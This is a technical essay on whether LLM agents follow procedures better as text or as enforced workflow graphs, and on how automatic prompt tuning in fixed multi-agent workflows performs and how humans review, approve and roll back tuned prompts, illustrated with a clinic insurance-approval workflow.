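Developers can give an agent the text of a procedure written for people, or they can turn the procedure into a graph and have software guide the agent through it. If agents follow the graph more faithfully than the text, that is a reason to use fixed workflows even where no auditor asks for them.

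*SOP-Bench* shows how well agents do with text alone. It has 2,411 tasks based on procedures from 12 business fields, including patient intake, aircraft inspection and checks on business customers. In the February 2026 version, experts drafted the procedures before an LLM refined them. Nandi and colleagues gave both of their agents the full text of each procedure. These are the results with Claude 4 Opus, the best model on average for both agents:

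| Procedure | Simple tool-calling agent | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 92% | 100% |
| Referral abuse, harder version | 98% | 96% |
| Aircraft inspection | 45% | 97% |
| Video annotation | 37% | 38% |
| Checks on business customers | 43% | 31% |
| Average of all 13 procedures | 68% | 72% |

The 52-percentage-point difference in the aircraft result came from how the agents worked through the procedure, since both used the same model and text. On average, though, ReAct gained only four points and took a third longer.

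Complicated branching didn't necessarily cause the agents' failures. The harder referral-abuse procedure has 28 steps and 12 decision points, and both agents handled it almost perfectly. Video annotation has only eight steps and two decision points, but its text is the longest in the benchmark and it comes with 26 tools, 20 of them irrelevant. When Nandi and colleagues removed those 20, the success rate of a ReAct agent using Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 20.8% to 37%. A fixed workflow can give each step only the tools it needs, which should help in the same way. But developers could also remove irrelevant tools for an agent that reads the procedure as text.

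Ye and colleagues built SOP-Agent, a system that turns procedures into graphs. It tracks where the agent is in the graph and shows it only the next possible actions and the conditions for each. It also hides tools that don't belong to those actions. They tested it with GPT-4 on 134 household tasks in a text-based game, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. Given worked examples, SOP-Agent completed 88.8% of the tasks, while an ordinary ReAct agent with the same examples completed 84.3%, or six fewer tasks.

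The ReAct agent didn't have the procedure in any form, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the graph was better than text. The results do suggest that worked examples matter as much as a procedure. Without the examples, SOP-Agent's score fell to 80.6%, below the ReAct agent, which had examples but no procedure. On 200 questions that required searching Wikipedia, the procedure raised the share of exact answers only slightly, from 44.8% to 46.4%.

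SOP-Agent also didn't always follow its procedure. In one task, it had to examine an object under a desk lamp. The procedure was to pick up the object, but the agent often picked up the lamp instead. Guiding an agent with a graph therefore gives less control than having code carry out the step, because the agent still decides how to use each tool.

Ye and colleagues report 99.8% accuracy on a customer-service test they built. They credit this partly to "SOP engineering", which means revising the procedure to make the agent more reliable. An organisation that must follow an approved procedure might need approval for such revisions.

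The largest gains come from Pei and colleagues' fault-finding system, Flow-of-Action. They created 90 faults of nine types in their simulated shop. Each system could name up to three causes per fault. The score averages how well the system identified each fault's location and type, with a small deduction for wrong guesses.

| System | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, without procedures | 19.2 | 35.5 |
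| Flow-of-Action | 54.1 | 64.0 |
| Flow-of-Action without instructions on how to use the procedures | 27.5 | Not tested |
| Flow-of-Action without procedures | 15.4 | Not tested |

The third row comes closest to answering the question. When the agents kept the procedures but lost the recommended sequence for finding one, turning it into code and running it, their score fell by half. Clear instructions about order evidently helped a great deal, but they were only part of the prompt, so the result supports improving the prompt text as much as it supports using a workflow graph.

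Flow-of-Action enforces order within a single procedure. Pei and colleagues found that agents carrying out the steps one at a time often made mistakes, because the result of one step could distract them from the next. The researchers had an LLM convert the whole procedure into code that runs from start to finish. An agent can't skip a step partway through, but the LLM can leave one out when it writes the code.

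None of these experiments compares a procedure given as text with the same procedure enforced by code as a graph, using the same model and tools. A fair test would also include a version that describes the graph in words, to separate the benefit of clearer instructions from the benefit of enforcement. The results are also old for this field. SOP-Agent and Flow-of-Action used GPT-4 or earlier models, and the newest models in *SOP-Bench* are from late 2025. Stronger models may follow text more reliably, which would make enforcement less useful.

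A graph may still help the people who have to approve the workflow. In *PADME* (2025), an LLM splits a written procedure into segments, turns each into a small graph and joins these into a single graph that software can run. Experts can then correct its steps and links, which is much easier, according to the paper, than checking the raw text. They would still need to check the graph against the original procedure, because an LLM could merge the Texas health centre's two insurance checks into one and still produce a tidy graph.

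## How automatic tuning works inside a fixed workflow

A correct graph can still produce wrong answers, because an agent's actions at each step depend on settings the graph doesn't show. Developers can adjust those settings by hand or have software try many versions and keep the one that scores best.

### What remains adjustable

Eight kinds of setting can change while the topology stays the same.

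| Setting | What it changes | How software tunes it | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How an agent reads its input and words its output | Proposes new wordings and scores them | The full text, in plain language |
| Worked examples | Which past cases the agent imitates | Collects examples from successful runs and tries combinations | The examples, though their effect is hard to predict |
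| Message instructions | What one agent passes on and how the next one uses it | Rewrites the sender's and receiver's instructions together | Two short texts, best read side by side |
| Model choice | An agent's ability, cost and habits | Tries models from a list | A new name, which reveals little about behaviour |
| Sampling settings | How much answers vary between runs | Compares a few values over repeated runs | One or two numbers |
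| Decision threshold | How readily a step raises a flag | Compares the errors at each cut-off on labelled cases | One number and the errors that go with it |
| Retrieved documents | The evidence an agent sees | Varies the sources it searches and how many results it returns | A list of sources, which may be long |
| Model weights | Potentially everything the model does | Trains the model further on scored runs | Billions of numbers that nobody can usefully read |

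A threshold often takes the least computation of these to tune, because the software can reuse old outputs. Suppose the risk agent scores each request from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that a document is missing. The clinic has 1,000 past requests, 100 of which lacked a document. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent flags 80 of those 100, along with 45 complete requests. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags 92 of the 100, along with 150 complete requests. The lower threshold catches 12 more incomplete requests but raises 105 more false alarms. Software can calculate this in a moment, but people at the clinic have to decide whether catching the extra incomplete requests is worth the nurses' time.

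Changes to the retrieved documents are easy to overlook. If the clinic adds an insurer's new policy to the collection and forgets to remove the old one, the coverage agent may quote either, even though its prompt, its model and the graph haven't changed.

### What software may change

The table shows which settings can technically be tuned. An organisation still has to decide which of them software may propose to change, and who approves the proposals. The clinic might let an optimiser reword the agents' task instructions, require a manager to choose the risk agent's threshold, and forbid any change to the rules on patient privacy.

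A single agent's instructions can contain all three kinds of material. Bai and Shi describe several layers, from top to bottom: universal rules, such as those on safety and tool use; instructions about the agent's role in the product; conventions for a particular project; and reusable guidance for certain kinds of task. In their experiments, they treat most of this as one "system prompt" and leave tuning the layers separately to future work. An optimiser that rewrites the whole text could therefore reword a safety rule while trying to improve the layout of an answer.

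Developers can prevent this by storing the protected text separately and having ordinary code join it to the tuned text when the workflow runs. *From Agents to Edges* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds prompts this way. Its optimiser can rewrite the instructions about messages between agents, but not those that define each agent's role. This protects a rule's wording but not its effect, because a tuned sentence such as "always give a definite verdict" could still contradict a protected one that tells the agent to refer doubtful cases to a person.

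### The problem that MASPOB addresses

MASPOB, the method that Hong and colleagues propose for fixed workflows, tunes only the prompts. Each agent has a set of candidate prompts, and a combination c = (p₁, p₂, …, p_N) contains one prompt for each of the N agents. The score of a combination is its average result over a set of cases D:

s(c | D) = average of m(MAS(c, x), y) over the cases (x, y) in D

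Here x is the input, y is the correct answer, MAS(c, x) is the workflow's output with those prompts, and m measures how well the output matches the answer. The aim is to find the combination with the highest score on a validation set, which is the set of cases used during the search:

c* = the c that maximises s(c | D_validation)

The software may test only a limited number of combinations, and Hong and colleagues set the limit at 50. They name three difficulties.

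The first is that each test takes many model calls, because the software has to run the whole workflow on every validation case to score one combination. The insurance workflow has three LLM agents before the nurse. If the clinic uses 100 past requests and each agent makes one model call, 50 tests take 50 × 100 × 3 = 15,000 calls. The clinic also needs an expert's verdict on each of the 100 requests so that the software can mark the results without asking anyone again.

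Agents also depend on one another, so the best prompt for one depends on the prompts of the others. Suppose the coverage agent can report the policy's conditions as a paragraph or as a numbered list, and the necessity agent has one prompt suited to each format:

| | Necessity prompt expects a paragraph | Necessity prompt expects a list |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage agent writes a paragraph | 80% correct | 72% correct |
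| Coverage agent writes a list | 74% correct | 86% correct |

Starting from two paragraph prompts, changing either prompt alone makes the workflow worse. Changing both raises accuracy by six percentage points.

Finally, each added agent multiplies the number of prompt combinations. With 20 prompts per agent, three agents have 20³ = 8,000 combinations and eight have 20⁸ = 25.6 billion.

### How MASPOB searches

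MASPOB saves most of the cost by predicting how well a combination will do before running it. It works as follows:

1. An LLM writes 19 alternatives to each agent's original prompt, which makes 20 candidates per agent.
2. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The software picks five combinations at random, runs the workflow with each of them on the validation cases and records the scores.
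4. It trains a small neural network on these results to predict a combination's score from the embeddings and the workflow's links.
5. Starting from the best combination so far, it takes one agent at a time. It predicts the score with each of that agent's 20 prompts, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and keeps the prompt with the highest total before moving to the next agent.
6. It runs the workflow with the resulting combination on the validation cases, records the real score and retrains the network.
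7. It repeats steps 5 and 6 for 45 rounds and returns the combination with the highest measured score.

The last step is a useful safeguard, since a combination can't win on a prediction alone.

#### Predicting a score from the graph

The predictor is a graph neural network, a model that learns from points and the links between them. Each point represents an agent and starts with the embedding of that agent's prompt. The network then mixes in values from linked agents, giving more weight to links that help predict the scores. It averages the results over all agents and converts the average into a predicted score, μ(c), between 0 and 1.

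Hong and colleagues use a single round of mixing, so in the insurance chain the values for the coverage prompt mix with those for the necessity prompt but not directly with those for the risk prompt. The links still carry useful information. When the researchers replaced the predictor with a network that ignored them, the resulting prompts scored lower on all six benchmarks.

#### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

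A search that always chose the highest prediction could get stuck, because early predictions rest on only five results. MASPOB therefore favours combinations unlike those it has tested. It joins the embeddings of all the prompts in a combination into one long vector, Φ(c) (phi), and calculates the uncertainty as

σ(c) = √(Φ(c)ᵀ M⁻¹ Φ(c))

The matrix M records which combinations the software has already tested. It starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, and each test adds Φ(c)Φ(c)ᵀ to it. In the simplest case, where Φ(c) has length 1 and M starts as the identity matrix, an untested combination has an uncertainty of 1. Testing it once reduces this to 1/√2, or about 0.71, and testing it four times reduces it to 1/√5, or about 0.45. The uncertainty of similar combinations also falls, so the software doesn't waste tests on near-copies.

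The total that MASPOB maximises is the upper confidence bound, or UCB:

UCB(c) = μ(c) + α · σ(c)

α (alpha) sets how much the search values exploration, and Hong and colleagues use 0.2. Suppose one combination has a predicted score of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while another has a predicted score of 0.77 and an uncertainty of 0.4. Their totals are 0.82 and 0.85, so the software tests the second. With α at 0.05 the totals would be 0.805 and 0.79, and it would test the first.

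#### Improving one agent at a time

Predictions are cheap, but 25.6 billion of them would still take too long. Changing one agent's prompt at a time, a technique called coordinate ascent, needs only 20 predictions per agent:

| Agents | Possible combinations | Predictions per round | Share of combinations that 50 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 160 | About one in 512 million |

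Hong and colleagues compared coordinate ascent with predicting the score of every combination in each round, using a question-answering workflow with three agents. Coordinate ascent took 15.9 seconds and the exhaustive version took 8,801, with little difference in the quality of the prompts.

In the two-format example, coordinate ascent can miss the better pair because both single changes look bad. The uncertainty bonus may lead the search to try one of them anyway, and it could then find the better pair. MASPOB also has an optional mode that changes two linked agents together, which takes 20 × 20 = 400 predictions for those two agents, still a manageable number.

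#### What experts can check before the search

MASPOB chooses from prompts that exist before the search begins, so the clinic's experts could first read all 60 candidates for its three agents and remove any they wouldn't accept. They would still have to test how the chosen prompts worked together, because they could not read all 8,000 combinations.

In the 19 alternatives, Hong and colleagues have the LLM keep each agent's role and input slots but vary such things as the agent's output format, how it verifies its work and how it handles errors. In the insurance workflow, one candidate might tell the necessity agent to ask for a missing document and another might tell it to treat the condition as unmet, so patients would get different decisions even though the agent's role is the same.

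A fixed list of candidates also limits what the search can find. If none of the 20 prompts tells the necessity agent how to treat a letter from another clinic, the search can't supply that instruction, even though a nurse could write it in a minute.

### Methods that tune examples, hand-offs, models or weights

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier method, MIPRO, that tunes worked examples along with instructions. It runs the workflow on training cases and, when the final result is good, saves each step's input and output as a possible example for that step. Developers need correct answers only for the workflow's final output, so experts don't have to label each agent's work.

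This shortcut assumes that a good result came from good steps. If the necessity agent misread a condition but the patient qualified anyway, MIPRO could save the misreading as an example to imitate. Examples from a clinic would also contain patients' details, so someone would have to check and anonymise them.

MIPRO has an LLM write instructions from a summary of the data and the program, and some successful examples. A statistical model then learns which instructions and examples tend to appear in high-scoring combinations, and picks the next combination to try. MIPRO usually tests each combination on a small random batch of cases, and periodically checks the most promising one on the full training set. Unlike MASPOB's predictor, the statistical model has no direct information about the links between agents. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that examples often brought the largest gains, while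 instructions mattered more for tasks with conditional rules. An insurer's policy is full of such rules, so a clinic would probably need to tune both.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *MAPRO*, score each prompt and each hand-off between two agents separately. The quality of a combination is the product of all these scores. For a chain of three agents with prompt scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95 and hand-off scores of 0.90 and 0.95, it is

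0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.69

One poor hand-off therefore lowers the total even if every agent is good at its own job. MAPRO finds the best combination with an algorithm called belief propagation. In a three-agent chain with 20 candidate prompts per agent, it could first find the best third prompt for each possible second prompt. It would then find the best second prompt for each possible first prompt, taking the third into account. This takes 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 comparisons instead of 8,000, and it finds the best total exactly. But the scores are an LLM's estimates, so the combination with the best total may not work best.

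MAPRO also writes new prompts. After a run, each agent points out faults in what it received from the agents before it. An LLM uses these comments and the final result to make small edits to the current best prompts. Small edits keep the search close to prompts that already work and are easier for a person to review.

PACO, a method from Lin and colleagues, tunes the hand-off between agents. They give the example of an agent that sees two values, 10 and 10, and correctly reports a mean of 10. The next agent has a third value, 100, and must find the mean of all three. If it averages the two numbers it has, it gets 55, but the right answer is 40. Fixing this requires changing both agents' instructions, so that the first sends the number of values along with their mean and the second uses that number.

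PACO therefore edits both sets of instructions together, along with a shared convention for what the message means. It chooses which link to work on based on the gains from earlier edits, with a bonus for links it has tried less often. An LLM proposes two revisions, then two more after seeing how the first two perform. The best candidates then have to beat the original on new cases. The links and each agent's access to information stay the same. In the insurance workflow, PACO could therefore make the risk agent's message to the nurse more complete, but it couldn't send her the coverage finding directly.

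Choosing a model for each agent can reduce costs, since a simple lookup may not need the strongest one. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) tune prompts and choose models together. Their method, UniMASO, takes into account how well an agent does its own job, how its output affects the next agent, how good the final answer is and what the whole run costs. When they tuned the prompts first and assigned the models afterwards, average accuracy fell and running costs roughly doubled. They suggest that a prompt tuned for one model may not suit the model that replaces it. An organisation that changes models to save money should therefore expect to submit new prompts for approval at the same time.

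*UnityMAS-O* (2026) goes further and trains the models' weights while keeping the user's workflow. It runs the workflow on practice tasks and rewards each agent for its own output, for the final result or for both. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Several agents can share one set of weights, or each can have its own. Sharing takes less memory, but training the shared model to improve the necessity review could also change how it performs the coverage lookup. With separate weights, the clinic would know which agent had changed. In both cases reviewers would have to rely on tests, because they can't read a change in weights as they could a new prompt.

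All these methods tune settings for a particular graph. According to *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation*, the resulting prompts are optimal only for the graph that produced the feedback. If the clinic's experts later approve an extra checking agent, the old prompts may no longer be the best, even for agents whose tasks haven't changed.

### Reviewing a tuned prompt before release

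None of these optimisers needs to run on live requests. A clinic can run one on a copy of its workflow and treat the result as a proposal. *PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026) presents a Sony tool that supports much of this process. The tool works on a fixed acyclic graph and, in its normal mode, leaves each prompt change to a developer.

#### Finding the step to change

PROTEA runs the workflow on a saved set of test cases, and an LLM scores each agent's output from 0 to 1. By default, a score of 0.8 or higher is a pass, a score from 0.55 up to 0.8 is a warning, and anything lower is a failure. The tool colours the steps on the graph accordingly and gives a reason for each score, so the developer doesn't have to read every trace in full.

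Most teams have correct answers only for the final output. PROTEA works backwards from the correct final output, asking an LLM what each earlier step should have produced. For example, if the correct result for an insurance request is "send back, no record of physiotherapy", the necessity agent should have marked the physiotherapy condition as unmet. The developer can correct these expected outputs, since the LLM may have got them wrong.

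#### Reading the old and new prompts side by side

When the developer selects a step, PROTEA proposes a new prompt and shows it next to the old one. The developer can accept it, edit it or discard it. PROTEA also rejects proposals that copy test questions into the prompt, which would raise the score without making the agent better at new cases.

A comparison for the necessity agent might look like this:

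| Old prompt | Proposed prompt |
|---|---|
| Compare the policy's conditions with the medical record. | Compare the policy's conditions with the medical record. |
| State whether each condition is met. | State whether each condition is met, and quote the condition in full. |
| (No instruction) | If a document is missing, treat the condition as unmet. |

The second row changes how the agent presents its answer. The third adds a rule about patients, which could conflict with the clinic's written procedure if staff must first ask the doctor for the document. Someone who knows the procedure could spot this quickly, but a developer might see only a sensible clarification, so the clinic should also have a nurse or compliance officer read the comparison.

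The old and new prompts are harder to compare when an optimiser has reworded everything, as MASPOB may do. The developer can separate the proposal into individual changes and retest the workflow without each in turn. If only two of ten changes affect the score, the developer can check that those two work together and then submit a prompt with only them. This takes about a dozen extra tests of the workflow but leaves the experts with much less to approve.

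#### Testing on cases the optimiser has not seen

After each accepted edit, PROTEA reruns the entire workflow on the same test cases to check whether improving one agent has caused problems later in the workflow. The final check needs cases that weren't used during tuning, as it does in a structural search.

Kawamura and colleagues report that their tool helped raise accuracy from 64.3% to 83.9% in a document-inspection workflow with five agents. The workflow was close to production use and had to apply strict policy rules, which makes it more relevant to compliance work than most benchmarks. People wrote and approved the new prompts. But the test set contained only several dozen documents, and the researchers don't report testing the prompts on documents that weren't used in the editing, so some of the gain may not carry over to new documents.

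Lin and colleagues set a better example of how to divide the data. They used 400 questions to try out edits, another 100 to choose the final configuration and 800 new ones to test it. Cai and colleagues took their 50 tuning questions from the same set they later used to measure accuracy, although they removed the answers first. They also tried two configurations on a different set of questions. A clinic would do better to keep even the inputs of its test cases away from the optimiser, which can fit prompts to the kinds of request in a set without seeing the verdicts.

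The old and new prompts should also face the same cases. Suppose the clinic tests both on 300 new requests:

| | New prompts right | New prompts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts right | 270 | 5 |
| Old prompts wrong | 15 | 10 |

Accuracy rises from 91.7% to 95%. The two versions differ on 20 requests, and the new prompts are right on 15 of them. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Experts should read the other five requests, which only the old prompts got right. If all five come from patients with the same insurer, the clinic may reject the new prompts despite their higher overall accuracy. Running each version several times would help show which differences are due to chance.

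This kind of test can stop a change that makes the workflow less accurate. Bai and Shi found that prompt tuning lowered accuracy in several of their set-ups.

#### Signing off the change

The person who approves the release should see the comparison of the prompts, the results on the new cases and the list of cases that got worse. The record should also identify the model version and other settings, since the test results apply only to that combination. PROTEA provides much of this material by saving the prompts, outputs and scores from each run. But six experienced developers who tried it wanted clearer records of where each version came from and evidence that the LLM's scores were reliable.

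PROTEA also has an automatic mode that edits and retests prompts without waiting for a developer. It keeps an edit only if repeated checks show an improvement. Kawamura and colleagues tried it on five workflows with deliberately minimal prompts, and the best score rose in four of them. Each trial used a single query, and they compared the best score during tuning with the average of three runs without tuning, which favours the tuned version. A clinic could still use this mode to propose edits overnight, if a person approved them before release.

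#### Going back to the old version

PROTEA can restore an earlier set of prompts. Restoring the whole set matters because an optimiser may have chosen the prompts to work together. If each of three agents has an old and a new prompt, there are eight possible combinations, and the clinic may have tested only the all-old and all-new ones. Restoring only the necessity agent's old prompt would then put an untested combination into use. The clinic also needs to keep access to the model for which it approved the old prompts.

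It helps to decide in advance what will trigger a return to the old version. For example, the clinic might go back if nurses declined more than 8% of requests in a week, up from the usual 5%. At about 770 requests a week, that would be more than 61 declined instead of about 38.

Restoring the old prompts affects only future requests. Patients the clinic wrongly turned away under the new prompts would still be waiting for treatment, so each request's record should show which prompt version handled it. Staff could then find those cases and review them again.

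## How much tuning gains, and what is lost without structural search

Testing and approving new prompts takes experts' time. Whether that time is well spent depends on how much tuning improves accuracy, and on how much more an organisation could gain by also changing the workflow's structure.

### What MASPOB gained on public tests

Hong and colleagues tested MASPOB on six public benchmarks, two each in question answering, programming and mathematics. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each prompt optimiser could score 50 combinations of prompts on a validation set of at most 100 questions. The researchers then ran the winning combination three times on separate test questions.

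| Benchmark | Single direct call | AFlow workflow, untuned | Tuned with MIPRO | Tuned with MASPOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 60.36 | 73.42 | 74.37 | 75.43 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 53.09 | 79.48 | 79.13 | 82.28 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.31 | 91.09 | 91.35 | 94.15 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 69.11 | 79.96 | 80.65 | 80.65 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.80 | 93.36 | 92.80 | 93.90 |
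| MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.71 | 53.83 | 54.90 | 57.05 |
| Average | 68.56 | 78.52 | 78.87 | 80.58 |

MASPOB's average is 12.02 points above the direct call. The untuned workflow accounts for 9.96 of those points, and prompt tuning for the other 2.06. The "fixed" graphs in this experiment and their first prompts came from AFlow, the structural search method. Hong and colleagues therefore tuned prompts inside graphs already improved by structural search, which they say high-stakes organisations can't use. Prompt tuning might gain more or less on a graph that experts drew from a hospital procedure. None of the benchmarks came from auditing, medicine or standard operating procedures.

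Some of the differences are also small. The 3.06-point gain on HumanEval is about four programs out of 131. The reported spread covers only reruns of the winning prompts, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between searches. An appendix lists higher scores for MIPRO on two benchmarks than the main results do, with no explanation. With those scores, MASPOB's average lead over MIPRO would fall from 1.71 points to 1.30.

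Tuning gained less in larger workflows. When Hong and colleagues replaced graphs of two or three agents with graphs of seven or eight on three benchmarks, MASPOB's gain fell from 2.62 points to 0.94, and MIPRO made the workflows slightly worse. Tuning also gained less with a stronger model. On DROP, HumanEval and MATH, it added 3.03 points with GPT-4o-mini but only 1.16 with Qwen3-32B. MASPOB led MIPRO by 0.22 points with Qwen3-32B.

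The highest-scoring prompt can be hard to justify to a reviewer. HotpotQA's questions are about facts from Wikipedia, yet the best prompt for its answering agent includes an instruction to account for negative numbers, zeros and correct units. A compliance officer would want to know why that instruction is there, and the developers might only be able to say that the prompt scored well on 100 questions.

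### Gains on models from 2026

Cai and colleagues reran MASPOB on five open-weight models released in 2026. They used a fixed workflow in which three specialist agents work in parallel and a fourth combines their answers. People wrote the initial prompts, so this workflow is closer to an expert-designed one than AFlow's graphs are. The scores are averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, tool use, programming and question answering.

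| Model | Untuned | Tuned with MASPOB | Gain in points | Increase in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.80 | 60.04 | 1.24 | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.43 | 63.68 | 1.25 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66.80 | 68.14 | 1.34 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.41 | 67.61 | 1.20 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.17 | 69.58 | 1.41 | 14% |

The gain was about the same for every model. If the 1.3-point gain carried over to the clinic's 40,000 requests a year, it would mean about 520 more correct decisions. The true gain could be lower, because the tuning questions overlapped with the test questions. The choice of optimiser also matters, since the statistical search method behind MIPRO lowered the average on four of the five models.

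### When tuning makes a workflow worse

In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi tuned prompts for nine tasks in five arrangements of agents. All the agents used Qwen3.5-9B with extended reasoning switched off. The optimiser was a version of GEPA, in which an LLM reads records of past runs and rewrites one agent's prompt at a time. Results ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Untuned | Tuned | Change |
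|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does the whole task | 49.9 | 54.1 | +4.2 |
| Independent | Agents answer separately and then vote | 58.3 | 57.8 | −0.5 |
| Sequential | Each agent passes its output to the next | 58.4 | 58.9 | +0.5 |
| Centralised | A coordinator hands out subtasks and combines the results | 56.2 | 57.8 | +1.6 |
| Decentralised | Agents exchange messages once before the system settles on an answer | 59.0 | 61.3 | +2.3 |

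On average, tuning helped a single agent more than any of the groups.

The 24-point gain came on a test of calling software functions correctly, where tuning raised the accuracy of a chain of agents built in the CrewAI framework from 60% to 84%. A chain built for the same test in another framework, LangGraph, started at 84% and fell to 80% after tuning, so the best result in the study only brought a weak workflow up to the level at which another had started. The scores on this test are all multiples of four, which suggests that it had as few as 25 questions, in which case the gain was six more correct answers.

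The 16-point loss came on competition mathematics, where the score for a group of independent agents fell from 76% to 60%. Bai and Shi suggest that agents working in parallel may cancel out one another's improvements when an optimiser revises their prompts without coordination. Voting also works best when agents make different mistakes, so prompts that push them all towards the same method could make voting less useful.

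As a safeguard against such losses, Bai and Shi kept new prompts only if they beat the old ones on 25 validation questions. The prompts that lost 16 points must have passed that check, which can happen by luck. If the true accuracies are 76% and 60%, and the two versions' errors are independent, the worse version scores higher about 8% of the time on 25 questions, but only about once in 100,000 times on 299 questions. Those are the chances for a single candidate, and an optimiser tries many, which makes it more likely that at least one worse version passes.

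In an approved system, a fall of this size would mean 40 errors in every 100 cases instead of the 24 expected from validation. At 40,000 cases a year, that is 6,400 extra errors, and the approved diagram would still be accurate. The fall is strong evidence for the stricter view that new prompts need their own test before release. It is weaker evidence against automatic tuning itself, since a large enough test on fresh cases would have caught the problem.

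#### Tasks, team size and message format

Tuning helped more with programming (3.7 points on average) and tool use (4.3) than with reasoning (1.3). Bai and Shi think prompts have more effect when each agent's work is explicit and easy to check. In the insurance workflow, tuning might therefore help more with looking up a policy, which resembles tool use, than with the harder task of deciding whether a treatment is necessary, which is closer to reasoning.

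On two benchmarks, the average change fell as teams grew, from +2.4 points with two agents to +0.6 with four, −0.9 with eight and −2.1 with ten. In the worst case, a coordinator with ten agents answering HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell from 17% to 5%.

The gain from tuning also depended on the format of the agents' messages. With GEPA, tuning added 1.6 points when agents wrote freely, 2.4 when they filled in labelled fields and 4.3 when they had to use a strict template. Most of the template's larger gain made up for accuracy it had lost before tuning, when it scored 17.9% against 21.1% for free text. After tuning, free text was still slightly ahead, at 22.8% against 22.1%. With a second optimiser, adapted from MIPRO, the template finished ahead, at 24.1% against 21.3%. An organisation that already needs structured messages for its audit trail may have more to gain from tuning, but the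 results don't clearly favour adopting a template for accuracy alone.

### What a better structure could add

Bai and Shi used the same model and tasks for every arrangement, so their scores also give some idea of how much structure matters. Every untuned group scored higher on average than the tuned single agent, although the groups also made more model calls.

The best arrangement depended on the task. On competition mathematics, the decentralised group scored 81% and the centralised one 66%. The four untuned groups averaged 58.0% across the nine tasks. Choosing the best of the four for each task would raise this average to 62.9%, a gain of about five points, whereas tuning prompts added about one point on average across the same four groups. Part of the five-point gain is luck, because the best group for each task was chosen by its test score.

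Cai and colleagues' results with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, suggest the same. Average scores were 66.36 for independent agents, 66.96 for a decentralised group and 68.17 for the centralised workflow. A system that chose the next agent after each step scored 70.08 and cost 27% less to run than the centralised one. The gap between the best and worst of these four is 3.7 points, compared with a gain of 1.4 from MASPOB's tuning. A fixed workflow rules out choosing agents step by step, but the system that did so also had agent roles written for each benchmark, so better instructions may explain some of its lead.

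Other evidence suggests that prompts are at least as important. *Multi-Agent Design*, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, found that tuning one agent's prompt used computing power more efficiently on mathematics problems than adding agents to vote, criticise or debate. On HotpotQA, even with prompts tuned for each arrangement, only debate improved on a single agent, by about 3%. The other arrangements made no difference or lowered the score. An organisation that forgoes structural search therefore gives up a chance to find one of the few useful structures.

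Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, kept every workflow that AFlow tried instead of only the winners. This gave them 28,568 workflows for solving 26 kinds of logic puzzle, using GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. They then looked for features that went with higher scores, and checked them on searches they had held back:

| Feature of the workflow | Typical difference in score |
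|---|---|
| Agents take turns adding to a shared document | +13.5 points |
| Agents start by working alone, and one step combines their answers | −4.5 points |
| Prompts are longer than the median for that puzzle | +11.8 points |

The prompt feature has about as large an effect as the structural ones, but these are correlations. AFlow changes prompts and structure in the same search, so workflows with long prompts may do well for other reasons.

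Cadet and colleagues also found that prompts with more named slots scored about 5.9 points higher. When a workflow runs, software fills each slot with material such as the original puzzle or other agents' answers. Cadet and colleagues count slots as a prompt feature, but under Hong and colleagues' definition, a slot that brings in another agent's output creates a link between agents. Some of the apparent benefit of better prompts may therefore come from changes that aren't possible when the topology is fixed.

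#### Separate agents and running costs

The value of a searched workflow also depends on what it replaces. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini on the same six benchmarks as Hong and colleagues. AFlow's workflows averaged 78.9%, six points above a direct call but only 3.6 points above a single call that asked the model to reason step by step. Hong and colleagues found a ten-point gap over a direct call.

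In the same study, one agent carried out all of AFlow's steps in a single conversation, taking each role in turn. It averaged 77.7%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on separate agents. The agent still followed the steps AFlow had found, so this doesn't show that structure is unimportant. It could also see the whole conversation at every step. In the insurance workflow, this would let the risk check see the policy's conditions, which the approved chain doesn't send there directly. A clinic that merged its agents this way would change the flow of information even if it kept the steps in the same order.

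Structural search can also save money. The study's own search method, OneFlow, rewards low cost as well as accuracy. Its workflows averaged 79.0%, about the same as AFlow's, but cost $2.14 instead of $6.28 to run on all six tests. An organisation that keeps an inefficient graph may lose more in running costs than in accuracy, though a search that rewards savings may also remove useful checks.

### Structural search on medical and financial questions

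*AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two structural search methods, AFlow and ADAS, on medical exam questions (MedQA) and a Chinese test of financial knowledge (FinEval). It also tested several hand-made workflows. The best of these was Reflexion, in which the system criticises and revises its own answer.

| Method | MedQA, GPT-4o-mini | FinEval, GPT-4o-mini | MedQA, Llama-3.1-8B | FinEval, Llama-3.1-8B |
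|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direct call | 66.8 | 65.9 | 41.5 | 33.8 |
| Reflexion (hand-made) | 78.9 | 67.1 | 47.3 | 41.2 |
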